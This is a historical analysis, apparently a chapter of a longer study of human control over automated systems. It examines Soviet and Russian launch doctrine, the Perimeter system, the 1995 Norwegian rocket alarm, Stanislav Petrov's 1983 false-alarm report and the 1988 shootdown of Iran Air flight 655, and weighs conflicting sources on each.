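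Soviet planners chose differently. In the late 1960s a high-level commission considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of a "deep second strike", meaning retaliation after the country had absorbed the attack. Podvig reconstructs the procedure from memoirs, interviews and a few documents:

1. Satellites or radars generate an alarm, and several command centres assess it. Some alarms may also go to the top automatically.
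2. The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they issue a preliminary command. It connects the channels that carry launch orders, which in peacetime cannot physically do so.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
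5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch. They might choose not to respond to a single explosion if they thought it was an accident.

An officer at the first step, such as Stanislav Petrov during the satellite alarm of 1983, was several levels below anyone who could issue the preliminary command.

Geography was one reason for this caution. The Soviet Union had no radars near American missile bases, so its radars detected incoming missiles late. Satellites could confirm an attack but added little time for a decision. Planners also expected enough missiles to survive an attack to retaliate, so a leader who accepted the losses had less reason to hurry. They expected this partly because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still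 destroy 80 targets in the United States.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving to what Podvig calls launch from under attack. This differs from the similarly named American option because Soviet leaders would still wait for nuclear explosions, but could then fire while other warheads were on their way. Engineers therefore strengthened missiles and equipment so that a missile could take off even after a warhead had hit a neighbouring silo.

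Other accounts conflict with this one. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, listed launch on warning among the main Soviet options. In that account, the leader could order a launch once satellites had detected missiles and radars had confirmed them. Podvig revised this description later, after Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence official, told him that leaders would have waited for explosions. Blair, by contrast, argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved. Khromov's inside knowledge makes Podvig's later account more persuasive, but that account depends heavily on one man's memory, and Podvig accepts that the equipment could have supported a launch on warning.

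### The same false alert under different rules

Suppose a satellite falsely reports a large missile attack and every officer below the national leader believes it.

| Doctrine | Most that leaders can do on the warning | What must still happen before a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| American launch-under-attack option | Order a launch | The president believes the warning and chooses to launch |
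| Soviet deep second strike | Issue the preliminary command | Detectors report nuclear explosions, and leaders order a launch |
| Soviet launch from under attack | Issue the preliminary command | The same, but leaders plan to fire sooner after the first explosions |
| Russian doctrine since 2020, if practice follows the text | Order a launch | Leaders believe the warning and choose to launch |

The Soviet rows follow Podvig's account. Under both Soviet doctrines, a false warning alone would not have led to a launch. Detectors on the ground would also have had to report explosions that had not occurred, which is a very different kind of error, or leaders would have had to mistake a real explosion with another cause, such as a weapon accident, for an attack. These conditions protected against a mistaken launch even if the duty officer misjudged the warning.

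But the preliminary command carried its own risk. It made a launch physically possible and could authorise a reserve command post to fire if the leaders died. Podvig thinks leaders might have issued it fairly readily because it was not a launch order. An adversary who detected the preparations could not be sure that a launch had not been ordered.

The fourth row is uncertain. Russia's published 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use if there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking the country or its allies, and a 2024 revision added massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep opponents guessing and that the old procedure may survive. He writes that if Russia has really moved to launch on warning, false alarms have become more dangerous.

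### Perimeter

Another problem with waiting for an attack is that the first warheads might kill the people who have to order the response. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 study which found that American analysts had understated Soviet fears of a first strike.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", as a backup way to send launch orders. Command rockets would fly over the missile bases and broadcast the order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their local crews. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes an apparent test on 13 November 1984, when a rocket lifted off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia and an intercontinental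 missile left its silo in Kazakhstan about forty minutes later.

The same chapter gives three conditions for a launch without a direct order from the leader. Equipment must confirm that contact with the leader has been lost, detectors must register nuclear explosions on national territory, and the leader must have given permission beforehand. Podvig adds that the reserve post must establish that the General Staff's central command post is gone too.

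Accounts differ on who would then decide. According to Engadget's book extract *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, a low-ranking officer in a bunker would. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises a journalist's report of a single man with a launch button, while the National Security Archive refers to a few people. RAND calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without oversight from national leaders, which could still be true of a system with a crew in the bunker.

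Soviet documents provide better evidence on full automation. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they might have switched on in a crisis after warning the enemy. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. In the original plan, Perimeter would have fired after a set time unless someone stopped it. According to the 2001 chapter, planners worried that they might be unable to stop the sequence. They rejected having a human on the loop and kept one in the loop.

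It is less clear whether that person would have had practical control. The crew would have had evidence of explosions but perhaps nobody to consult, and Podvig says the extent of their freedom is unknown. If they were under orders to launch once every condition was met, they would have had little choice. Blair was uneasy about giving launch orders to so few people in such an automated system. However, Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely at an earlier stage, because a leader confident of retaliation has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

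### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole and was due to reach an altitude of about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected it and apparently generated an alarm. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site. According to Forden, its flight looked to the radar's operators like that of an American Trident missile launched to blind Russian radars by exploding a nuclear warhead high in the atmosphere.

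Norway's foreign ministry sent letters warning neighbouring countries on 21 December 1994, giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch period of 15 January to 10 February. Russian officials later assured Norway's ambassador that Moscow had received the letter and passed it on to the relevant departments. Chatham House, a London research institute, cites conflicting claims that the Russian foreign ministry failed to forward it to the military and that it got lost in the mail. The Nuclear Museum also reports that the radar crews never received the message, and quotes a Russian journalist on how exhausted warning officers could be by the end of a shift. Even skilled operators could not have recognised a rocket they had never heard of, so the failure lay mainly in the organisation that should have told them.

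The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget terminal, to talk to military leaders during the incident. Many accounts treat this as the first time a Soviet or Russian leader had activated the briefcase in response to an alert. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin activated it. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed the activation, and some evidence suggests that officials only showed Yeltsin the terminal a day later. Podvig supports his doubts with findings from a 2015 oral history workshop, for which the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas brought together Norwegian, American and Russian participants. Pelopidas discusses the workshop in *The closest we came to nuclear war*.

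Yeltsin had political reasons to look decisive. The Independent reported at the time that he was desperate to restore his authority during the war in Chechnya, and it doubted that the world had been in real danger.

Others describe a much closer call. Forden writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least", to launch a full-scale attack, and EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says on a history page that it almost did. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". It also cites a former Russian diplomat who said the alarm reached Yeltsin's briefcase but officials quickly recognised the mistake.

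Forden's evidence weakens his claim. Russian satellites monitored the American missile fields continuously, so Yeltsin's display would have shown that no mass attack was coming from there. The satellites did not cover the whole ocean, so they could not rule out a single missile from a submarine. But a single missile would have been a poor reason to start a nuclear war, even for an officer who feared that more might follow.

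By Podvig's account, the most Russia's leaders could have done under the standard procedure was issue the preliminary command, and no one who has described the incident says they did. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the Russian military insisted that the system had worked as intended by stopping the alarm in time. That is fair as far as the launch decision goes, but the alarm could have been avoided. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards. When Chatham House studied the case in 2022, Russia and Norway still had no dedicated centres for exchanging launch notices like the centres Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987.

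## Whether one officer's judgement decided the outcome: the Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer in charge of the shift, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later became known as "the man who saved the world". That title is accurate only if Petrov recognised the error and reported it, his report shaped what his superiors did, and they would have started a nuclear war without it. There is good evidence that he made the report, but little evidence of how his superiors used it. The best account of Soviet procedure suggests that they would not have launched missiles whatever he told them.

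### Five launches in a few minutes

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the centre's job was to validate the satellites' warnings and forward them to the main early-warning command post. Chatham House reports that Petrov was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

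Many accounts of the alarm draw on the American journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for The Washington Post in 1999 and later wrote a book on the Cold War arms race. Korducki (2025) retells the book's version in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. A siren sounded, and "LAUNCH" lit up in red letters on a wall panel. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Reports of more missiles followed, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Chatham House adds that a 3 on Petrov's console stood for the highest level of reliability.

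Petrov told the Sun Journal that he shouted at his crew over an intercom to sit down and get on with their work, and that he himself had "legs of cotton". He reached his conclusion after about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles. He had learned in training that an American first strike would involve hundreds, and five could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. This was a sound argument against a deliberate attack, but it could not rule out an accidental launch. It also depended on the form the error happened to take, since Petrov would have lost his best argument if the same fault had produced 300 launches. Similarly, in June 1980, the random numbers on American screens had helped officers there to disbelieve them.

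Petrov also distrusted the satellites, with good reason. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) found that only seven of the first thirteen worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and eleven of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way. The system had been on combat duty only since 1982. In the summer of 1983, one new satellite failed to reach its working orbit and another destroyed itself after less than four months. Petrov knew the faults first-hand from several weeks spent debugging the main computer. According to Chatham House, even the top reliability rating made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give it under the conditions that night.

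Most accounts add that no radar had confirmed the launches. Forden and his co-authors estimate that the satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars at most 15, so a radar would have detected a real missile no earlier than about 15 minutes after its launch. If Petrov decided within five minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar confirmation could support his judgement later but could hardly have justified it at the time.

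Petrov described his reasoning in different ways. In the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, he said that if he had used only his brain he would have had to report a real strike, but his intuition told him otherwise. Yet he immediately argued that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles from a single position, which is a logical inference. Elsewhere he put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. His intuition probably drew on much of what he knew about the computer and American strategy, even if he could not have set it out as an argument in the time he had.

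### How sunlight could look like missiles

The satellites' orbit made the false alarm possible. Each Oko satellite orbited the Earth twice a day in a long ellipse, at altitudes from about 600 to about 39,700 kilometres. On the high part of its path, it viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile's hot exhaust would appear against black space. Unlike American satellites, Oko satellites could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface.

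Podvig gives other reasons for the design. A satellite that stayed above one point on the equator and could watch the United States from directly overhead would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory. Launching satellites into that higher orbit also cost more, which was hard to justify when they lasted about two years. In the elliptical orbit, each satellite could watch the missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that seven were working on the night of the alarm.

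The shallow angle should also have protected the sensors from reflected sunlight, because light from the ground passed through a lot of air, which absorbed much of it. Forden and colleagues reconstructed how this protection could have failed. When the alarm sounded, the satellite Cosmos-1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the Sun were in line. High clouds over the base would have been above much of that air. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox these could have reflected a strong beam into the infrared sensor, like mirrors. The computer would have counted more launches as different clouds caught the light.

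They call this a guess because they worked out the positions of the Sun and the satellite but did not confirm that there were high clouds over Montana. A Soviet inquiry also blamed reflected sunlight, according to the South China Morning Post. Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle the Sun's reflections. These explanations are compatible, since sunlight could have reached the sensor and the software could have failed to reject it.

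This account is harder to reconcile with Chatham House's statement that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the first warning. The designers had several satellites watch the same area from different positions so that sunlight would be unlikely to mislead all of them at once. If the readings did match, either the reflection reached more than one satellite or the other data were not really separate. Even a true match would have been poor confirmation, because the satellites used the same kind of sensor and the same software.

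Petrov had one other source, the wide-angle infrared and visible-light images of the Earth that small telescopes on the satellites sent to operators as an extra check. The images did not help that night, which Chatham House attributes to the weather.

### What Petrov told his superiors

Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. Other people's accounts differ on what he did after concluding that the warning was false. WGBH says he recorded a malfunction instead of alerting his superiors, while RFE/RL says he had orders to pass the warning up and did not. Forden and colleagues say that he "took no action". In these versions, he prevented a war by not reporting a false warning.

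Petrov's own words contradict the accounts in which he didn't report the alarm. "I reported the attack was false," he told the South China Morning Post, and according to the Sun Journal's interview with him, he called his superiors and said so in a firm voice. He probably could not have hidden the alarm. According to Hoffman's 1999 interview, quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), the alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Forden and his co-authors considered this possible because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. His contribution was therefore to tell his superiors that a warning they had already received, or were about to receive, was false.

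The evidence for the alarm includes sources other than Petrov. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev brought it to public notice in memoirs published in the 1990s. *C3I False Alarms*, a list of Soviet warning failures, also gives the date as 26 September 1983 and the cause as sunlight reflected from clouds. A semi-official Russian history places the episode in July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake. The explanation by Forden and his colleagues favours September, since it requires the Sun to be where it is near the autumn equinox. The evidence for what Petrov thought during those minutes, however, comes from interviews he gave many years later.

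### What his report could change

At least three command centres above Serpukhov-15 would have assessed the warning before it reached the Soviet leader. They belonged to the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig told Korducki that a launch alert moved up this chain automatically and that Petrov could neither order a retaliatory strike nor stop one. False alarms were fairly common, and the officers above him had procedures for checking them.

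Petrov's report may still have mattered. The General Staff received the computer's alert automatically, but Petrov was in the best position to tell them whether the computer was working. If the General Staff did call him, its officers apparently wanted that explanation. By reporting a false alarm, he gave them a reason to wait. If he had confirmed the attack, they could have waited only by rejecting both the computer's alert and the judgement of the officer responsible for checking it.

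The number of layers is a poor measure of safety if each layer relies on the one below. Suppose each of the three staffs above Petrov had a one in four chance of believing a false warning that he had confirmed. If they judged it independently, all three would believe it in one case out of 64. If the upper two accepted the conclusion of the staff below them, all three would believe it in one case out of four. The less his superiors checked for themselves, the more Petrov's report mattered, and the published accounts do not establish how much they checked.

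The sources are also unclear about how far the alarm travelled. Chatham House writes that senior Soviet officials are generally thought not to have discussed the details at the time, but notes that accounts differ. Petrov's superiors may have stopped the alarm because of his report, or they may have reached the same conclusion from their own data. He deserves full credit for being right under pressure, but the available evidence cannot show that his report stopped the alarm from going further.

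### Whether a different report could have led to war

People who believe that Petrov prevented a nuclear war can make a serious case without claiming that he could launch missiles himself. Their case starts with the politics of 1983. Since 1981 the KGB had been collecting signs of an American surprise attack in an operation called RYaN, and its inflated reports increased the demand for more. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for missile defences. In June, according to the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov warned the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "red line" beyond which miscalculation could bring war. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concluded that the Soviet war scare was real.

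Earlier that month, on 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. According to Chatham House, radar operators had confused it with an American reconnaissance aircraft, and officers on the ground did not reconsider when the fighter pilot reported flashing lights. This shows that experienced officers senior to a console operator could misjudge a threat and then disregard evidence against their view.

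A confirmed report from Petrov would have reached leaders who already feared an attack. Chatham House estimates that they would have had eight to fifteen minutes to check it. *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) describes the word "LAUNCH" on the panel as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today, 2016) states that the alarm nearly led to nuclear war.

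Podvig argues that these accounts assume the wrong doctrine. Under the Soviet procedure he describes, a warning alone could have led to the preliminary command but not to a launch. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. If he is right, the word "LAUNCH" described what the computer had detected and did not start a retaliatory strike.

Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that Soviet planners built the system to detect a massive attack and did not require it to deal with a few missiles. The September 1983 alarm reported only five. Even if Soviet leaders had believed it, they would have had little to gain from firing early, because enough of their forces would have survived such a small attack. They could have waited half an hour to find out whether anything exploded.

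Russia's mission to the United Nations has also said that nuclear retaliation requires several sources to confirm an attack. The Russian government has an interest in making its procedures look safe, but the statement fits the design of the early-warning system, in which radars formed a second layer. The Oko alarm alone would not have met this requirement.

The radar check, however, had weaknesses. Podvig writes that the network of that period did not cover approaches from the north and north-west. A large attack would still have passed within range of some radars, but a lack of radar detections could not have ruled out five missiles with certainty. The Sun could also interfere with radar, and *C3I False Alarms* reports that solar noise produced warnings at two sites, Sevastopol and Balkhash, on the same day in December 1982. This interference arose differently from the reflections behind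 Oko's false alarm, so simultaneous false alarms were unlikely, but the Sun could affect both kinds of sensor.

The political tension could also have weakened the ordinary safeguards. Soviet planners expected a crisis lasting hours or days before any nuclear attack, which would give them time to put their forces on alert. A warning of an attack with no preceding crisis should therefore have seemed suspicious. But officers who saw the events of 1983 as that crisis might have found the warning easier to believe.

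On the available evidence, a confirmation from Petrov would most likely not have led directly to a launch, but it could have led to a higher alert or a preliminary command, which the United States might have detected and responded to. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack. He bases his account of the doctrine on how the Soviet Union built its forces and on the gaps in its satellite and radar coverage, but no doctrine could guarantee how frightened leaders would behave. His argument refutes the claim that war was almost certain, but it leaves some chance that Petrov's judgement prevented something dangerous.

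### An inquiry and no medal

Petrov's colleagues congratulated him once it was clear that no missiles were coming. A special commission then questioned him for many hours, according to the South China Morning Post, and nobody thanked him. He believed the investigators wanted to blame him for the false alarm to avoid admitting that the army had rushed flawed equipment into service.

The army neither promoted nor disciplined him, according to the news site TwoCircles. He later said that he received no award because the people who investigated the alarm were responsible for the fault. In a 2004 interview quoted by Chatham House, he said that decorating him would have meant blaming someone else, above all the system's eminent designers, who had received billions in funding. This is his interpretation, but the semi-official history that dates the alarm to July gives it some support. It describes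 a "stern conversation" about the alarm between the defence minister and the system's chief designer, which suggests that senior officials did hold the designers responsible, at least in private.

Petrov received recognition from abroad after the story became public. In *Forgotten Hero Honored*, Mattern describes the World Citizen Award that Petrov received in 2004 and quotes him expressing lingering bitterness about how the army had treated him. Petrov consistently said he was not a hero.

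Engineers later changed the hardware and software to filter out reflections. In 1984 the Soviet Union also placed an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic. Forden and colleagues connect this with the false alarm, because two satellites watching from very different directions would not both receive the same reflection. According to Podvig, however, the Soviet Union had registered the position in 1981 and told the international regulator that it would start using it in 1982, so the alarm may have made the satellite more urgent but was not the original reason for it.

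### Whether he followed the rules or broke them

Petrov met the skill condition for practical control because he was an engineer who knew the computer's faults from experience. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, thought it important that nobody had trained Petrov to tick boxes and accept the computer's assessment as final. Another officer with the same few minutes might not have known what to doubt.

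Petrov had enough time to make a first judgement, but not enough to wait for the radars. He also had little independent information, because the other satellites shared the weaknesses of the first and the telescope images were inconclusive. He could add his own knowledge of how a nuclear attack would probably begin and how often the equipment failed. That knowledge did not depend on the display, but it could only suggest that the alarm was false, not prove it.

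He had even less power to stop or reverse the process. If the alert had gone up the chain of command automatically, he could not recall it. He could only add his own assessment and hope that his superiors, who could hold back a launch, believed him.

Accounts disagree most about whether Petrov had the authority to reject the warning. Chatham House says he acted in spite of standard operating procedures, and RFE/RL portrays him as disobeying orders. But if the centre's job was to validate warnings, as Forden and his co-authors write, the rules must have allowed an officer there to find a warning invalid. Petrov also appears to have reported to his superiors as they required. The claim that he broke the rules to prevent a war comes largely from accounts in which he told nobody about the warning.

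Petrov went against the expectations of the system's designers. According to Podvig, they were especially proud that computers, rather than people, assessed the satellite data. By contradicting a warning with the highest reliability rating, Petrov was rejecting that principle in front of his superiors, and Podvig thinks this took courage.

Petrov therefore had control mainly because procedure placed an officer between the satellites and the main command centre to give an assessment. But procedure did not lead him to the right answer, since an officer who trusted the computer could have followed the same rules and confirmed the attack. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had reported a real strike, according to an article posted by the National Security Archive.

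## Whether the crew or the machine was at fault: Iran Air flight 655 in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the computer that Stanislav Petrov rightly distrusted in 1983, the one on Vincennes recorded the situation correctly. Its record showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civil transponder code, but members of the crew reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

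The main official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Its author, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. His superiors General George Crist, head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added written opinions. All three thought that the equipment had worked as designed and that the captain, William Rogers, had acted reasonably given what he was hearing, but they disagreed about which of the crew's mistakes had mattered.

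### A gun battle and warnings of attack

Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. Under rules of engagement revised afterwards, American captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

On 25 June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. American intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. An F-14 had flown a patrol from Bandar Abbas on each of the eight days before the shootdown, and on the last two the patrol began at about 10:30 local time. Flight 655 took off at 10:17, so the ship's crew had some reason to expect a fighter. But ten civil flights were also due to leave the airport that Sunday.

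At about 9:45 the crew of Vincennes's helicopter reported gunfire from Iranian speedboats. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13, four minutes before the airliner took off. One of Vincennes's two guns jammed at 10:20. To keep the other pointing at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell around the crew in the combat information centre, the room from which they ran the battle.

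### Seven minutes

The table compares the ship's recorded data with what the crew reported or did. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, civil code 6760 | Several people believe they hear a report of an Iranian fighter taking off. |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule and does not match the flight. |
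| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civil code only | The supervisor reports a military code, and an operator labels the track an F-14. |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells the captain that it may be an airliner. The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away. |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire. Some operators later remember a descent. |
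| 10:23 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | Soon after this point, an operator starts reporting that the altitude is falling. |
| 10:24:05 | Inside 12 miles, above 12,300 feet | The captain turns the firing key. |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first missile leaves the ship. |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit. |

Vincennes later reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and transmitting a military code, all of which was wrong.

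Flight 655 was a regular flight, but it left 27 minutes late. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, blames the failure to find it in the schedule partly on the delay, the dark room and a difference in time zones.

The pilot also did not answer the American ships' warnings. Some went out on a military frequency. Those on the civil distress frequency addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft and gave its course and speed, and only the last, from the frigate USS Sides, identified it by its transponder code. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to listen to the distress frequency. According to Cox, none of the warnings went out on a traffic-control frequency. American warships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civil band, and retuning it could take an hour.

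### A military code from the runway

The label "F-14" came largely from one IFF reply. When the identification supervisor selected the new track, his equipment began listening for transponder replies at the aircraft's distance at that moment, over the airfield. He had to move this listening zone, called a range gate, by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left the track selected for almost 90 seconds without doing so. The gate stayed near the runway while the symbol on his screen moved towards the ship.

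The supervisor saw the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, in Mode II, a military form of IFF. The weather probably explains how the ship received it. A layer of air close to the sea was acting as a duct, carrying radio signals much farther than usual, so the ship's IFF challenge could have reached a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas and the aircraft's reply could have reached the ship. Nobody established which aircraft had sent the code. But Crist noted that it appeared only once, and the ship's main system never attached it to the airliner, which fits Fogarty's reconstruction.

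The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator who passed reports to the officers, then challenged the aircraft again and received only a civil code, but the F-14 label stayed. The crew had some reason to keep it, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civil codes. Under the task force's rules, every track from Iran also began as "unknown assumed enemy", so removing the F-14 label would have left the airliner with another hostile one. Crowe therefore argued that the false code was not a critical error, since the crew would have treated the track in much the same way without it. Crist ordered the rule corrected.

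### Climbing or descending

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting a descent at every gap on the ship's crowded internal voice circuit. According to Crist, he said the aircraft was descending 1,000 feet per mile. It was actually climbing at about 300 feet per mile.

Each console showed altitude as a number on a small readout once the operator had selected the track. The four large screens that Captain Rogers and his senior officers watched did not show it. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an operator had to read the number at least twice and remember the first reading. The officer advising Rogers on the air battle had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it. He later said that he had worked with the people reporting the descent and had no reason to doubt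 them.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with distance, or read out distances that other people took for altitudes. At 12 miles the aircraft was a little above 12,000 feet, so a listener could have taken "eleven, ten, nine" for miles or for thousands of feet. Either mistake would explain a steady fall in the reported figure, though no recording of the circuit exists to confirm it.

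A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps offered Fogarty a broader explanation, "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is convinced of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. The coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since the report of the military code, and an attacking F-14 would be expected to descend, not climb like an airliner. The best evidence for this theory is that he kept his belief after his own second challenge failed to confirm it. However, the specialists arrived in Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and already knew what the crew had got wrong. The theory explains why people stopped looking for contrary evidence better than it explains why several of them remembered particular false altitudes.

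Some of those memories formed after the shot. One air controller recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles. According to the tapes, the aircraft passed through about that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea. Three other people, all listening to the same circuit, supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently.

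### The track-number hypothesis

Rogers offered a different explanation, that the operators read a true altitude but for the wrong aircraft. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives the fullest version, based partly on interviews with Rogers.

1. Vincennes's computer gave the airliner the track number 4474.
2. Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it over the ships' data link as 4131. Vincennes's computer recognised the match and adopted the second number. It did not alert anyone.
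3. Another American ship, USS Spruance, gave the free number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.
4. The British ship HMS Manchester joined the data link and passed this track to Vincennes.
5. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the details of the A-6, which was descending at about 450 knots.

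Fogarty's own timeline supports much of this. It shows the change of number and Manchester's report of a friendly aircraft under the number 4474. At 10:22 an operator at a missile fire-control console selected that number for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 knots Vincennes later reported for the supposed F-14, whereas the airliner never exceeded 385 knots in the data. Another operator remembered an altitude of 12,000 feet for a time when the airliner was at 8,400.

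Fogarty had reported no confusion of tracks on the data link, but his finding was that no second aircraft had carried the track number 4131. This does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns the other track number.

The hypothesis has weaknesses of its own. The captain's question does not appear in Fogarty's timeline, and Rogers had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed the numbering instead of his crew. The readout would also have shown the A-6 to the south-east, 110 miles away, when the contact everyone was worried about was 20 miles away to the north-east. The timing is also awkward, because the number 4474 dropped out of the system forty seconds after the operator selected it, probably just before the coordinator first reported a descent. The tapes show only one person calling up the A-6, but they do not record what the captain and his senior advisers selected at their own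 displays.

Dotterway tried to test the idea with 18 altitudes crew members remembered. The early ones mostly matched the airliner's altitude, while many of the later ones were thousands of feet too low. She took the two groups as evidence of two aircraft, but she had separated out the entries that disagreed most with the tapes. If the altitudes remembered from the last two minutes are too low for any reason, such as stress or the sight of the falling wreck on a display, entries chosen this way will show altitude falling over time.

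Cox states the mix-up as fact. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article from the same naval school, calls it only a possible explanation. The mix-up could explain the first mistaken answer and the wrong speed. Expectation and noise on the circuit may then have sustained the false reports of a descent. The surviving data are not enough to determine whether the mix-up caused those first errors.

### Whether the false descent mattered

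Fogarty and his superiors disagreed about whether Rogers would have fired if he had received the correct altitude. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent bore directly on the decision and may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this one piece of information was unlikely to have been decisive.

Crowe reasoned that the other signs of danger would have remained. The aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered. Even at 13,000 feet, an attacker 9 miles away could have descended and struck. Rogers testified that the altitude was one item among many. He also cited the military code, the rising speed, the aircraft's position a few miles from the centre of its air route and the earlier warnings of an attack.

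Several of these reasons were false or weak. The speed rose because the airliner was climbing after take-off. The airliner was inside the 20-mile-wide air route, but one of the large screens showed the route as a single line, so an aircraft near the edge could look as if it had strayed. The ship detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, which was evidence against its being an F-14, but the crew supposed the pilot had switched his radar off. An F-14 could also fly along an air route with a civil code, so almost no observation could have persuaded people who already suspected the aircraft that it was civilian.

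Crowe's defence of the captain implies that Rogers's final judgement made little difference. If correct data would not have changed the decision, the outcome depended mostly on the rule that treated an unidentified aircraft from Iran as hostile, and on the ship's position under an air route. In Crist's view, human control could have mattered more, but the crew's false report was also a more serious failure.

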